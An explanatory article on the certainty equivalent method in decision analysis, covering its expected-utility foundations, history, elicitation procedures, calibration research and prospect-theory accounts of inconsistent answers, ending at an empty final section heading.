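# The certainty equivalent method for eliciting utilities and probabilities

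## What the method asks and where it came from

The certainty equivalent method measures what outcomes, usually sums of money, are worth to a particular person by asking them about risk. A typical question is what guaranteed sum would be exactly as good as a fair coin flip that pays $1,000 on heads and nothing on tails. Psychologists and economists ask experimental subjects such questions, and decision analysts, who advise people and organisations on hard choices, ask their clients. They use the answers to work out a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for its worth to that person.

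The coin toss is a lottery, meaning an option that pays stated amounts with stated probabilities. Its expected value, the average payout over many tosses, is $500. Suppose a woman answers that $400 for sure would be just as good. Then $400 is her certainty equivalent for the lottery, and the $100 difference between the expected value and her answer is her risk premium, the amount of expected value she would give up to avoid the risk. A positive premium means she is risk-averse. If she had answered $550, her premium would be minus $50 and she would be risk-seeking.

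Converting the $400 into a utility requires a theory of how she chooses. Expected utility theory holds that she prefers the option with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If we assign $0 a utility of 0 and $1,000 a utility of 1, the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Since she finds $400 exactly as good as the coin toss, $400 must also have a utility of 0.5.

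The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, because utility has no natural zero or unit. Farquhar (1982) notes in *Utility Assessment Methods* that if u is a utility function for someone's preferences, then so is a + bu for any constants a and b, provided b is positive. Howard Raiffa, the Harvard decision theorist who did most to spread the method, compared utilities to temperature scales in his lecture notes, *Notes for: Foundations and Tools for Operations Research and the Management Sciences*. If the worst outcome is set at 32 and the best at 212, as on a Fahrenheit thermometer, $400 has a utility of 122, which is still halfway, and every comparison between options is unchanged. Because the scale is arbitrary, a utility of 0.5 for one person cannot be read as the same amount of satisfaction as 0.5 for another.

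One equation covers the whole family of questions. Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981), in *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, write it with S for the sure amount, G for the better outcome of the lottery, L for the worse one and p for the chance of G:

u(S) = p·u(G) + (1 − p)·u(L)

An analyst can fix any three of S, p, G and L and ask for the fourth, which makes four methods.

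| Method | What the analyst fixes | What the person states | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | p = 50%, G = $1,000, L = $0 | S | $400 |
| Probability equivalence | S = $400, G = $1,000, L = $0 | p | 50% |
| Gain equivalence | S = $400, p = 50%, L = $0 | G | $1,000 |
| Loss equivalence | S = $400, p = 50%, G = $1,000 | L | $0 |

If the theory is right, the four rows describe different ways of finding the same indifference, and an analyst may pick whichever question the client finds easiest. Later experiments found that people's answers to the different questions are often inconsistent. The first two questions are the most common, according to Hershey and colleagues. Probability equivalence needs the least arithmetic, because when the ends of the utility scale are set at 0 and 1, the probability that the person names is the utility of the sure amount.

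### The axioms behind the inference

All this assumes that the woman's preferences fit the equation. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed which simpler conditions on preferences, called axioms, guarantee that they do. Fishburn's review of such theories, *Subjective Expected Utility*, gives a version with three axioms.

The ordering axiom requires that she can rank any two options, ties included, and that her rankings never run in a circle. Continuity means that no outcome is so good or so bad that odds cannot offset it. If she prefers $1,000 to $400 and $400 to nothing, then she prefers a high enough chance of $1,000 to a sure $400, and a sure $400 to a low enough chance of $1,000. She is indifferent at some probability in between, which is the answer to the probability question. The certainty question requires slightly more, a sure outcome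 at every level of utility between best and worst. Money comes in fine enough steps for this, but jobs or states of health may not, and then the probability question can have an answer where the certainty question has none.

Under the independence axiom, if she prefers one option to another, she also prefers a given chance of the first to the same chance of the second, provided that whatever happens otherwise is the same in both cases. She can therefore swap any part of a lottery for something she finds equally good without changing what the whole is worth to her. Much of the method's usefulness comes from this axiom, which most rival theories of choice drop or weaken. With the axiom, she can value a lottery she may have no idea how to value directly, such as a 20% chance of $1,000, a 60% chance of $400 and a 20% chance of nothing. She has said that $400 is as good as the coin toss, so the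 coin toss can replace the $400. Half of the 60% then leads to $1,000 and half to nothing, which makes the whole lottery a 50% chance of $1,000, which she already values at $400.

Moscati points out in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* that the axioms also implicitly require the person answering to understand complicated odds as well as simple ones, take those odds at face value, and get no pleasure or distress from gambling itself.

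### From Ramsey's bets to poker dice

The idea that people value money by its utility rather than its amount goes back at least to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. Attempts to measure that utility from choices began in the twentieth century, and the first obstacle was that a choice reflects both what a person believes and what they want. Someone who turns down a bet on rain may think rain is unlikely, or may not care much for the prize. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* describes the problem as untangling what beliefs and desires each contribute to a choice.

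Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, proposed a solution in 1926. The experimenter first finds a proposition whose truth does not matter to the person in itself. He then checks whether she prefers to receive the better of two prizes if the proposition is true and the worse if it is false, or the reverse. If she has no preference, she must believe the proposition to degree one half, and it can serve as a fair coin. Her bets on it show how far apart various outcomes are in value to her. Once those values are known, her bets on other propositions show how strongly she believes them. Ramsey thus measured belief and value from the same choices without assuming any odds at the start. Few people noticed his essay until it was rediscovered around 1950.

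Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as known instead of measuring belief, which let them give both a proof and a method for measuring utility. Moscati illustrates the method with a man who is indifferent between $600 for sure and a lottery that pays $500 with probability 0.4 and $1,000 with probability 0.6. If u($500) = 0 and u($1,000) = 1, then u($600) = 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage saw in 1948 that such numbers could also be used to test the theory. Suppose the same man finds $1,000 for sure as good as a 20% chance of $10,000 with $500 otherwise. Then 1 = 0.2 × u($10,000), so $10,000 has a utility of 5. We can now predict a choice he has not yet faced. A 12% chance of $10,000, with $500 otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.12 × 5 = 0.6, so he should find it as good as $600. If he does not, he is not maximising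 expected utility.

Their friend Frederick Mosteller, a Harvard statistician, tried this on real people with Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology. They ran the experiment from February to May 1949 and published it as *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951). Ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen played a version of poker dice for small amounts of real money. For each gamble, they saw a card showing a poker hand and a prize. A player who accepted the gamble rolled five dice, won the prize if he beat the hand, and lost 5 cents if he did not. The experimenters told him the true odds.

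In terms of the equation, this is gain equivalence. The sure amount is the $0 that a player keeps by refusing, the worse outcome is the loss of 5 cents, the hand fixes the probability, and the experimenters look for the prize that makes the gamble just acceptable. They varied the prize because they thought most people know money better than probabilities. With u($0) = 0 and u(−5¢) = −1, indifference means 0 = p·u(prize) − (1 − p), so u(prize) = (1 − p)/p, which is the odds against winning. If a player beats a hand about one time in three, the prize that makes him indifferent has a utility of about 2. A player who cared only about the average payout would accept a prize of about 10 cents, and one who wanted 15 cents would be risk averse. Seven hands gave seven points on each player's utility curve.

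The experimenters needed a behavioural sign of indifference, because players at a dice table don't say when they are indifferent. They borrowed one from the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, who had found that people comparing two lights do not always give the same answer. They counted a player as indifferent to a gamble if he accepted it half the times he saw it.

The procedure produced a utility curve for every player except one Harvard student, whose choices were too erratic. The students tended to be risk-averse and the Guardsmen risk-seeking, which fits The Harvard Crimson's report that the students insisted on fair odds while the Guardsmen would bet without them. Mosteller and Nogee then used the curves to predict choices in more complicated gambles with two hands and two prizes. They reported that the predictions were not as good as they might have hoped, but were in the right direction.

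That result is modest, since it came from fifteen people playing for nickels. It did show that the theory made predictions that could fail, and that these had not clearly failed. Friedman and Savage said it justified only "mild optimism", and critics such as the French economist Maurice Allais remained unpersuaded. The psychologist Ward Edwards, another of Mosteller's students, had a sharper worry. If gamblers act on probabilities other than the stated ones, the equation has two unknowns, the utility and the probability, and one answer cannot determine both.

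### Raiffa's division of labour

Work at a business school then brought personal judgments of probability back in. In the late 1950s Raiffa joined Robert Schlaifer at Harvard, where Schlaifer, a scholar of classical Greek, taught statistics to future managers. A manager launching a product has no published odds to go by and must judge how well it will sell. Savage had given a full theory of choice with such personal probabilities in 1954, building on Ramsey. Pratt, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1964) offered what they called an elementary exposition in *The foundations of decision under uncertainty*. INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, describes the paper as a joint treatment of utility and subjective probability, intended as advice on how to choose.

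Fishburn groups their theory with those that bring in probabilities from outside. Here they come from a reference lottery, which has known odds and fixed prizes. To find how likely the woman thinks rain is tomorrow, we offer her a choice between a bet that pays $1,000 if it rains and a lottery that pays $1,000 with probability p. Both pay nothing otherwise. We vary p until she has no preference between them. If that happens at 30%, her probability of rain is 30%. Her utility for money doesn't affect the result, because both options have the same two prizes. The reference lottery can also measure utility. The utility of $400 is the p at which she finds the lottery as good as $400 for sure. This method separates probability from utility with much less effort than Ramsey needed, but only for someone who accepts the lottery's stated odds.

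According to INFORMS, Raiffa's 1968 book *Decision Analysis*, presented as a series of lectures, was the first to bring these foundations to a wide readership. In an example from his lecture notes, a Mr. Belmont must choose between two options and cannot easily see which is better. Each could lead to four of six possible consequences, ranked from A (the worst) to F (the best). He compares each intermediate consequence with a reference lottery between A and F, and finds, for instance, that E is as good as an 80% chance of F. A 40% chance of E then counts as a 32% chance of F. Once he has converted every consequence this way, each option amounts to an overall chance of F, and he should take the option with the higher chance.

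The notes also include an oil prospector, Mr. Chelsea, who faces a drilling venture with a 50% chance of losing $50,000, a 20% chance of losing $10,000, a 20% chance of making $100,000 and a 10% chance of making $200,000. On average it makes $13,000. He reads the four utilities (−1.2, −0.2, 1.0 and 1.3) off a curve he drew beforehand, weights them by the probabilities and gets −0.31, which on his curve is the utility of losing $17,000. His certainty equivalent is therefore minus $17,000, meaning he would pay up to that amount to get out of the venture, even though it makes money on average. His risk premium is $30,000.

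The person answers simple questions, and the analyst computes what those answers imply for a question that is too hard to answer directly. This assumes, as Hershey and colleagues put it, that expected utility describes people's basic preferences and can therefore guide them in more complex problems. Raiffa expected even the simple answers to conflict. He recalls in his memoir *Decision Analysis* (Raiffa, 2002), which shares its title with his earlier book, collecting probability judgments from engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. He and his colleagues warned the experts that their answers would conflict, asked the same thing in more than one way, and showed them the conflicts to make them think harder. Savage answered the complaint that such judgments were poor material to build on: "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void."

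Ralph Keeney, Raiffa's doctoral student, helped turn the approach into a routine in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. Farquhar summarises its procedure in five steps. The analyst first structures the problem and explains the questions, then establishes the general shape of the preferences, such as whether more is always better or whether the client is risk-averse throughout. Third, the analyst asks the lottery questions, either at several probabilities over the same two outcomes (the fractile method) or at 50-50 with earlier answers as the new outcomes (midpoint chaining). The analyst then fits a curve to the answers and finally checks it for consistency, going back to earlier steps when the client has second thoughts.

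The routine appeared around the time that confidence in such measurements gave way to scepticism, a shift that Moscati (2017), in *Expected utility theory and experimental utility measurement, 1950 - 1985*, dates to the mid-1970s. Part of the problem was the last step, where the client is supposed to repair the inconsistencies. Farquhar reports that when the psychologist Amos Tversky let people revise simple choices that violated expected utility, most were mildly embarrassed but very few changed their minds.

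## Turning answers into a utility curve or a probability

Most of the work in Farquhar's five steps goes into getting an answer that the client can then revise. To see how the steps fit together, suppose a man's utility for a prize of x dollars, between $0 and $1,000, is √(x/1000). A sure $250 has a utility of √0.25 = 0.5 for him, so he values the coin toss for $1,000 at $250. He is more cautious than the woman in the earlier example, who said $400. The analyst does not know his utility curve and has to work it out from his answers.

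### Preparing the questions

The first step, preparation, includes settling what the client owns when he answers. Farquhar distinguishes four settings. The client may own the lottery and name the lowest price he would sell it for, or own some money and name the highest price he would pay for the lottery. He may own neither and choose which to receive as a gift, or own both and choose which to give up.

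Even someone who follows expected utility perfectly can give different answers in these settings, because a person who owns a lottery is richer than one who doesn't. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of their total wealth and they have $1,000 in the bank. They would pay at most $437.50 for the coin toss, but if they already owned it, they would want at least about $457 to sell it. The analyst therefore has to pick one setting and use it throughout. In the examples below, the client has neither the money nor the lottery and chooses between them.

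Another problem with selling prices is that sellers like to make a profit. One remedy is to tell the client that the lottery will be auctioned and ask him for a reserve price, with no haggling afterwards. His best reserve price is his true minimum, because a higher one may lose him a bid he would gladly have taken and a lower one may force him to sell the lottery for less than it is worth to him.

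In the second step, the analyst looks for the general shape of the client's preferences. Ranking a few outcomes shows whether more is always better, as it usually is with money but not with body temperature, which has an ideal middle value. If more is always better, only one sure amount can match a given lottery. The analyst can then ask the client to choose between some even-chance lotteries and their averages, such as a coin toss between $200 and $400 or $300 for sure. A client who takes the sure amount every time is risk-averse, and his utility curve must flatten as the sums rise.

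### Finding the point of indifference

The third step is to compare the lotteries, and each comparison needs a point of indifference. The analyst can ask the client for it directly, which is quick but requires the client to come up with a number unaided.

With convergence, the analyst asks for a series of choices instead of a number. The respondent takes $500 over the coin toss, but prefers the toss to $100. He takes $300 over the toss, prefers the toss to $200, and cannot choose at $250, so $250 is his certainty equivalent. With bounding, the analyst stops sooner, say when the certainty equivalent must lie between $200 and $300, and narrows the range further only if the decision depends on it. If the real alternative to the toss is a sure $350, the analyst can stop there, because the respondent would take the $350 wherever in that range his certainty equivalent lies.

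### Three ways to the same curve

With $0 and $1,000 again at 0 and 1 on the utility scale, the analyst needs points in between. In the fractile method, he asks for the certainty equivalents of a 25%, a 50% and a 75% chance of $1,000, with nothing otherwise. The first lottery has an expected utility of 0.25, and the amount with that utility is 0.25² × $1,000 = $62.50. The other two answers are $250 and $562.50. The probability in each question is the utility of the answer, so the analyst doesn't have to calculate anything.

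Midpoint chaining uses only fair coin tosses. The first toss, between $0 and $1,000, is worth $250 to him, so $250 gets a utility of 0.5. A toss between $0 and $250 then has an expected utility of 0.25, and he values it at $62.50. A toss between $250 and $1,000 has an expected utility of 0.75, and he values it at $562.50. These are the same three points the fractile method gave.

Chaining also allows a consistency check. A toss between $62.50 and $562.50 has an expected utility of (0.25 + 0.75)/2 = 0.5, so he should value it at $250, the same as the first toss. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown*, note that the two answers must match for a perfect maximiser of expected utility but may differ in general.

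Probability equivalents give the same result. He values a sure $250 as much as a 50% chance of $1,000, so the utility of $250 is 0.5.

| Procedure | What the analyst offers | What the man answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fractile method | 25%, 50% and 75% chances of $1,000 | $62.50, $250, $562.50 |
| Midpoint chaining | Coin tosses between $0 and $1,000, $0 and $250, $250 and $1,000 | $250, $62.50, $562.50 |
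| Probability equivalents | $62.50, $250 and $562.50 for sure | 25%, 50%, 75% |

Real clients make mistakes, so the choice of procedure matters. Chaining uses only even chances, and the analyst can add one point at a time and stop when the client gets tired. But each answer becomes part of the next question. Suppose the man carelessly values the first toss at $280. The analyst gives $280 a utility of 0.5, although its true utility for him is 0.529. He then correctly values a toss between $0 and $280 at $70, and one between $280 and $1,000 at about $585. The analyst records utilities of 0.25 and 0.75 for these amounts, but the true ones are 0.265 and 0.765. Each later point therefore contains half of the first error. The final check reveals the inconsistency, because he values a toss between $70 and $585 at about $265 instead of $280. However, this gap is only half the size of the original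 slip.

Blavatskyy (2006) shows in *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions* that, with probability equivalents, a random error in one answer affects only the point it determines. The same is true of the fractile method. He still recommends midpoint chaining for drawing the utility curve, provided the analyst first finds the probability that the client treats as one half. His recommendation rests on an assumption about which questions people find hardest. He admits that experimenters had not yet measured the errors directly, but he cites two studies from the 1970s in which untrained people had more trouble naming probabilities than sums of money.

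The weakness of the fractile method is that every question spans the whole range and some need extreme odds. To find the sum with a utility of 0.01, the man would have to judge a 1% chance of $1,000, which on his curve is worth ten cents. Few people can do that reliably. Probability equivalents over the full range have the same problem, since the answer for a small sum is a small chance, but with them the analyst can bring the prizes closer together. A sure $10 matches a 10% chance of $1,000, but it also matches a 50% chance of $40, which is much easier to think about. This requires some extra algebra, because the analyst then needs the utility of $40 as well.

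Chaining doesn't escape the wide range either, because its first toss is between the two extremes. Two hydrologists, Krzysztofowicz and Duckstein, suggested cutting the range in two, finding a midpoint in each part, and joining the parts with one more coin toss. Farquhar found that the joint doesn't hold, because the answer to the last toss is a new sum whose utility is also unknown. His repair is to ask for a probability instead. Cut the range at $250 and call its unknown utility v. The midpoints are $62.50, with utility v/2, and $562.50, with utility (1 + v)/2. The analyst now asks what chance p of $562.50, with $62.50 otherwise, is as good as a sure $250:

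p(1 + v)/2 + (1 − p)v/2 = v

This simplifies to v = p. The man answers 50%, so $250 has a utility of 0.5, and he never had to consider a lottery between $0 and $1,000.

### Fitting a curve and checking it

In the fourth step the analyst fits a curve to the three points by picking a family of functions with the right general shape and finding the member that matches them. If utility is a power of the sum, u(x) = (x/1000)^a, one answer is enough to fix a. The man's $250 gives 0.25^a = 0.5, so a = 0.5 and his curve is a square root. The woman's $400 gives 0.4^a = 0.5, so a is about 0.76. Her curve then implies that she will value a 25% chance of $1,000 at $160 and a 75% chance at about $684. If her answers are quite different, the analyst needs another family, and finding one can take some trial and error. One analyst working on investment decisions began with a logarithmic curve and had to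 add two more parameters before it fitted.

The last step is to check the answers for consistency, but answers that agree within one procedure may come from a convenient rule rather than a preference. Suppose a client ignores risk and always names the midpoint between the two prizes. In midpoint chaining he answers $500, $250 and $750, and then $500 again for the check. He passes perfectly, and the analyst records a straight-line utility curve. This is why Farquhar repeats the advice from behavioural research to use more than one procedure.

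Analysts disagree about what to do when answers fail the consistency checks. In Keeney and Raiffa's routine, the client reconsiders the answers. The psychometrician Melvin Novick and the statistician Dennis Lindley accepted the inconsistencies, asked more questions than they needed, and fitted the curve that came closest to all the answers. This is easier on the client, but it treats every inconsistency as random error, and a fitted curve can't correct answers that are all biased in the same direction.

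### Reading a probability from a bet

The other half of an assessment concerns events without published odds. The earlier rain example matched a bet with a reference lottery over the same prizes, $1,000 or nothing, and a little algebra shows why that works. If E is the event and p is the lottery's chance of winning, indifference means

P(E)·u($1,000) + (1 − P(E))·u($0) = p·u($1,000) + (1 − p)·u($0)

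which we can rearrange as

(P(E) − p) × (u($1,000) − u($0)) = 0

The person prefers $1,000 to nothing, so the second factor isn't zero and P(E) must equal p, whatever the size of the prize or the shape of the utility curve. Experimental economists call p the matching probability. A reference lottery requires only one point of indifference. Healy points out in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of course slides, that learning a person's beliefs in Savage's framework would require their entire preference ranking, which would take too many questions to elicit.

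We can also skip the lottery and ask what the bet is worth in cash, but we then need the person's utility curve to turn the answer into a probability. Suppose the man says $360. His curve gives $360 a utility of √0.36 = 0.6, and since the bet has an expected utility of P(E), he thinks E is 60% likely. Reading his answer as a 36% chance would mistake his caution about money for doubt about E. A person with the same belief and a straight-line utility would have said $600. On the woman's curve, $360 would mean a probability of about 46%. Any error in the utility curve therefore ends up in the probability.

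One weakness of the reference lottery is that many people dislike betting on odds they don't know. Someone who thinks E is as likely as not may still prefer a lottery with a stated 48% chance because its odds are known. He might match a bet on E with a 45% lottery, and a bet on "not E" with a 45% lottery too. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, so an analyst who asks about both will at least notice the problem.

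The answer can also be distorted if the person has a stake in the event itself, because the algebra assumed that $1,000 is worth the same whether or not E happens. Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 50% chance of drought, but an extra $1,000 would be worth twice as much to him in a drought. The bet pays only if there is a drought, when he values the money more, while the lottery can pay whether or not there is one. He will therefore be indifferent only when the lottery gives him a 67% chance of winning, and an analyst who doesn't adjust for his stake will record that as his probability of drought.

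The stake can also be non-financial, since people like betting on their own ability. In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020) used a method designed to remove that attraction and concluded that matching probabilities overstated their subjects' true beliefs about themselves by 18%. Some of the apparent overconfidence in such experiments may therefore be a taste for betting on oneself.

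Experimenters usually use a version of the auction trick to give people a financial reason to answer honestly. The participant states a probability, and a computer then draws a chance of winning at random. If the drawn chance is higher than the stated probability, the participant plays a lottery with that chance of winning. Otherwise, they get the bet on the event. Overstating or understating the probability never gets them the better option, and it can leave them with the worse one. The method is named after its inventors, Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (BDM).

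*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared BDM with the binarized scoring rule and with simply asking, without payment for accuracy. The scoring rule gives a better chance at a fixed prize the closer the stated probability comes to what happens. The beliefs were induced, meaning that the experimenters supplied the information that determined the right answer. Both payment schemes took participants more time and effort than simply asking, and neither made them more accurate on average. The scoring rule produced systematically larger errors. BDM also did somewhat worse than asking, though less systematically, and people who were good with probabilities made smaller errors with it. The research network's summary, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, adds that participants who found BDM difficult often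 put in more effort and became more accurate.

This counts against BDM as an online form more than against the reference lottery. The participants had no reason to distort their answers, so the payments had little dishonesty to correct. They also had to understand the payment rule on their own, whereas a client making a series of simple choices with an analyst never has to see one.

### Assessing an unknown quantity

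Often the uncertainty is about a number, such as next year's sales, and a single probability isn't enough. The usual procedure is fractile assessment. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes it as starting with the median, the value that the true answer is equally likely to fall above or below. The person then gives the quartiles, which should leave a 25% chance that the truth is below the lower one and a 25% chance that it is above the upper one. One question in a classroom exercise from MIT OpenCourseWare is how many countries belong to the United Nations. A student might give a median of 180 and quartiles of 160 and 195. The true figure, 193, falls between her quartiles.

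This method's name makes it easy to confuse with the fractile method for utility. In the utility method, the client hears a probability of winning and says what the lottery is worth to him, and no answer is wrong. Here the student hears a probability and says where the true value of a quantity is likely to lie. She is well calibrated if about half of the true values fall inside her middle ranges, so it takes many answers, such as a hundred, to prove her wrong.

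*A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 2013) tested how often the truth falls outside the extreme values people give. The paper had circulated since 1969, and Lichtenstein and colleagues called it "surely the most referenced rough draft" in the field. The subjects were students in Harvard Business School courses who knew the basics of decision analysis. They gave a median, two quartiles and two extreme values for each quantity. For those who gave 1% and 99% values as their extremes, the truth should have fallen outside 2% of the time, but it did so 46% of the time. For those who gave one-in-a-thousand values, it should have fallen outside 0.2% of the time, but did so 40% of the time. When subjects were asked for "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values, the truth still fell outside 38% of the time.

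Alpert and Raiffa then tried to train three more groups. Each group assessed ten quantities, received a detailed report on its performance that urged members to spread their extreme values, and assessed ten more. In two of the groups combined, the share of true values inside the middle range rose from 33% to 44%, against an ideal of 50%, and surprises fell from 39% to 23%. In the third group, the share inside the middle range rose from 36% to 43%, and surprises fell from 21% to 9%. Training helped, but even the best group was surprised more than four times as often as it should have been.

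Other experimenters found similar results. In one study that Lichtenstein and colleagues single out as discouraging, people received years of past data with each question and were still surprised 42% of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's high temperature did best. Their middle ranges contained 54% of the true values. But another group of forecasters did badly, so practice with forecasts may not fully explain the good results.

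The order of the questions may be part of the reason. Someone who states the median first has that number in mind and may not move far enough from it when giving the quartiles. To avoid this, the analyst can name a value and ask the person for a probability, such as the probability that Canada's population exceeded 25 million in 1973. In an experiment comparing the two forms, people who gave values for stated probabilities were surprised 34% of the time, while people who gave probabilities for stated values were surprised only 5% of the time. The groups had just seven to nine members each, but the difference is large.

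Ranges that are too narrow do the most harm when a calculation combines several of them. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of a nuclear power safety study that described failure rates by their 5% and 95% limits at each level of the analysis. If experts set these limits too close together at every level, the errors compound.

An analyst could widen experts' ranges afterwards, but *Calibration of Probabilities* raises the objection that experts who suspect this may start adjusting their figures first. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, suggests that people widen their own ranges by writing down one that feels reasonable, assuming it has only a one-in-three chance of containing the truth, and making it about one and a half times as wide. For a bell-shaped distribution, that turns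 a 33% range into a 50% one. Alpert and Raiffa had considered telling people to spread out their middle ranges but decided that this was not enough, because the size of the error varied so much between questions and between people.

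## Why different versions of the question give different answers

In 1979 Peter Fishburn and Gary Kochenberger gathered 30 utility curves from five published studies. They split each curve at a target, such as no change in wealth, and classified each part as concave (flattening as the sums rise, a sign of risk aversion) or convex (steepening, a sign of risk-seeking). The most common combination was convex below the target and concave above it. Hershey and colleagues then sorted the 28 curves with a classified shape by the question each study had asked.

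| Question | Below target | Above target |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalents (17 curves) | 16 convex | 13 concave |
| Probability equivalents (11 curves) | 9 concave | 8 convex |

The two questions gave nearly opposite results. But the certainty equivalents came from three studies and the probability equivalents from two others, with different people facing different decisions, so the type of question may not explain the whole difference. Above the target, the difference was even in the opposite direction from that in later experiments, where probability questions usually made people look more cautious about gains. The comparison was mainly a good reason to ask the same people both questions.

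In the published version of their paper, *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* (1982), Hershey and his co-authors name five choices by the analyst that can change the curve:

- whether the client states a sum or a probability
- which probabilities and prizes the lotteries use
- whether the lotteries mix gains with losses
- whether the client takes on a risk or hands one over
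- how the analyst words the question

Expected utility theory cannot explain why answers change between versions of the question. Much of the research explains these changes with two ideas from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. The first is that people treat probabilities as if they were larger or smaller than stated, and the second is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

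### Weighted probabilities

In the 1992 version, a person multiplies the utility of a prize by a weight w(p) instead of by its probability p. Tversky and Kahneman proposed the formula

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and found a median γ of 0.61 for gains. A 1% chance then gets a weight of about 0.055, a 50% chance 0.42 and a 99% chance 0.91. The weight equals the probability at about one third.

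For a man whose utility for money is a straight line but who weights probabilities in this way, raising his chance of $1,000 from 50% to 51% is worth about $5, while raising it from 99% to 100% is worth $88. This is the certainty effect, the extra weight people give to an outcome because it is certain. It matters for both the certainty question and the probability question because each compares a sure amount with a lottery.

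An analyst who assumes expected utility will draw the wrong curve for this man, and the error depends on the procedure.

| Utility the analyst assigns | Correct sum | Fractile method | Midpoint chaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $250 | $291 | $177 |
| 0.5 | $500 | $421 | $421 |
| 0.75 | $750 | $568 | $664 |

He seems from the fractile answers to like risk when the chance of winning is small and to dislike it when the chance is large. Chaining makes him look cautious throughout, because every question uses a 50% chance, which he underweights. Unlike the three fractile answers, chaining includes a final check that exposes the problem. He values a toss between $177 and $664 at $382, when the analyst expects $421.

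Uday Karmarkar found in the 1970s that people's utility curves also depend on the probabilities in the questions. McCord and de Neufville (1983) found the same and drew the practical conclusion stated in their title, *Empirical Demonstration that Expected Utility Decision Analysis is Not Operational*.

An easy remedy is to ask about a probability that people tend not to distort. Tversky and Craig Fox used one third. The man in the example values a one-third chance of $1,000 at $336, close to its average payoff of $333. But as Wakker and Deneffe point out, this works only on average, and a particular client may distort one third too.

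### A moving reference point

Weighting cannot explain why the certainty question and the probability question disagree, because the two answers should be consistent whatever the man's weights are. He values the coin toss at $421 because a 50% chance has a weight of 0.421 for him. If the analyst instead asks him which chance of $1,000 is as good as a sure $421, he has to find the chance with a weight of 0.421, which is 50%.

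John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker tested whether people answer the two versions consistently in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985). They asked people for a certainty equivalent and later used that answer as the sure amount in a probability question. People who were consistent should have given the original probability. Hershey and Schoemaker also asked the questions in the opposite order, and they tested gains and losses separately. All four experiments found serious inconsistencies. Their size depended on a person's initial attitude to risk and on whether the question was about gains or losses.

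Random error could bias the answers, but not in the pattern Hershey and Schoemaker found. They preferred the explanation that the probability question changes how people see the lottery. When people are offered a sure $500, winning $1,000 looks like a gain of $500 and winning nothing looks like a loss of $500. If losses weigh more heavily than gains, people will want better odds before they give up the sure amount. Hershey and Schoemaker also examined five other explanations, including regret and deliberate misrepresentation, and none could account for the pattern by itself.

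Sprenger (2010), in *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, tested this idea with 136 students at the University of California, San Diego. Roughly half chose between a fixed lottery and a list of rising sure amounts, which gave certainty equivalents. The others chose between a fixed sure amount and a list of lotteries with a rising chance of winning, which gave probability equivalents. Prizes went up to $30, and one choice per student counted for real money. Sprenger called the choices "Option A" and "Option B" and never mentioned trading, so that students would not see either option as a gift to hold on to.

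The median certainty equivalents were close to the lotteries' average payouts, while the median probability equivalents showed clear risk aversion. The share of risk-averse answers was nearly twice as high with the probability question. The gap also appeared when the same people answered both questions. In a second group of 76, people wanted, on average, a 54% chance of $30 before giving up a sure $10, but their certainty equivalents implied that a 31% chance was worth $10 to them.

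Sprenger explains the gap with a model by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin. In its simplest form, people value an outcome at its amount in dollars, plus any gain over the reference point, minus any loss multiplied by a loss-aversion factor. Suppose this factor is 2 and the reference point is a sure $500. Winning $1,000 is then worth 1,000 + 500 = 1,500, and getting nothing is worth 0 − 2 × 500 = −1,000. The sure $500 is worth 500, because it is neither a gain nor a loss. The person is indifferent when

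1,500p − 1,000(1 − p) = 500

which gives p = 0.6. Without loss aversion, the answer would be 0.5. With the factor of 3.4 that Sprenger estimated from the students' answers, it would be 0.69.

In the certainty question the coin toss is the fixed option, so it becomes the reference point. Compared with the toss, a sure $500 is a $500 loss half the time and a $500 gain half the time. Losses count double here, so the sure $500 is worth 500 − 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 500 = 250. To value the toss itself, the model compares every possible result with every result the person might have expected. A quarter of the time he expects $1,000 and gets nothing, and a quarter of the time he expects nothing and gets $1,000. The toss is therefore also worth 500 − 0.25 × 2,000 + 0.25 × 1,000 = 250, and his certainty equivalent is exactly $500 however much he dislikes losses.

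This explanation assumes that people take whichever option stays fixed as their reference point. In a stricter version of the Kőszegi–Rabin model, people foresee what they will choose and the gap disappears, so Sprenger's results are evidence against that version. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that the gap may also arise because people pay more attention to whatever they have to state. Someone who must name a probability would then think harder about the risk of getting nothing.

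Eric Johnson and David Schkade found in *Bias in Utility Assessments* (1989) that the size and direction of the gap depended on the probability in the question and the distance between the prizes. Showing people an explicit starting number, or anchor, could also change both. People who answered by a rule of thumb showed significantly more bias than people who tried to work out something like an expected value. Loss aversion is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because an anchor gives people no obvious reason to dislike losses more or less. In the convergence procedure described earlier, an analyst who starts with a sure $500 may be supplying an anchor.

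### Repairs and their costs

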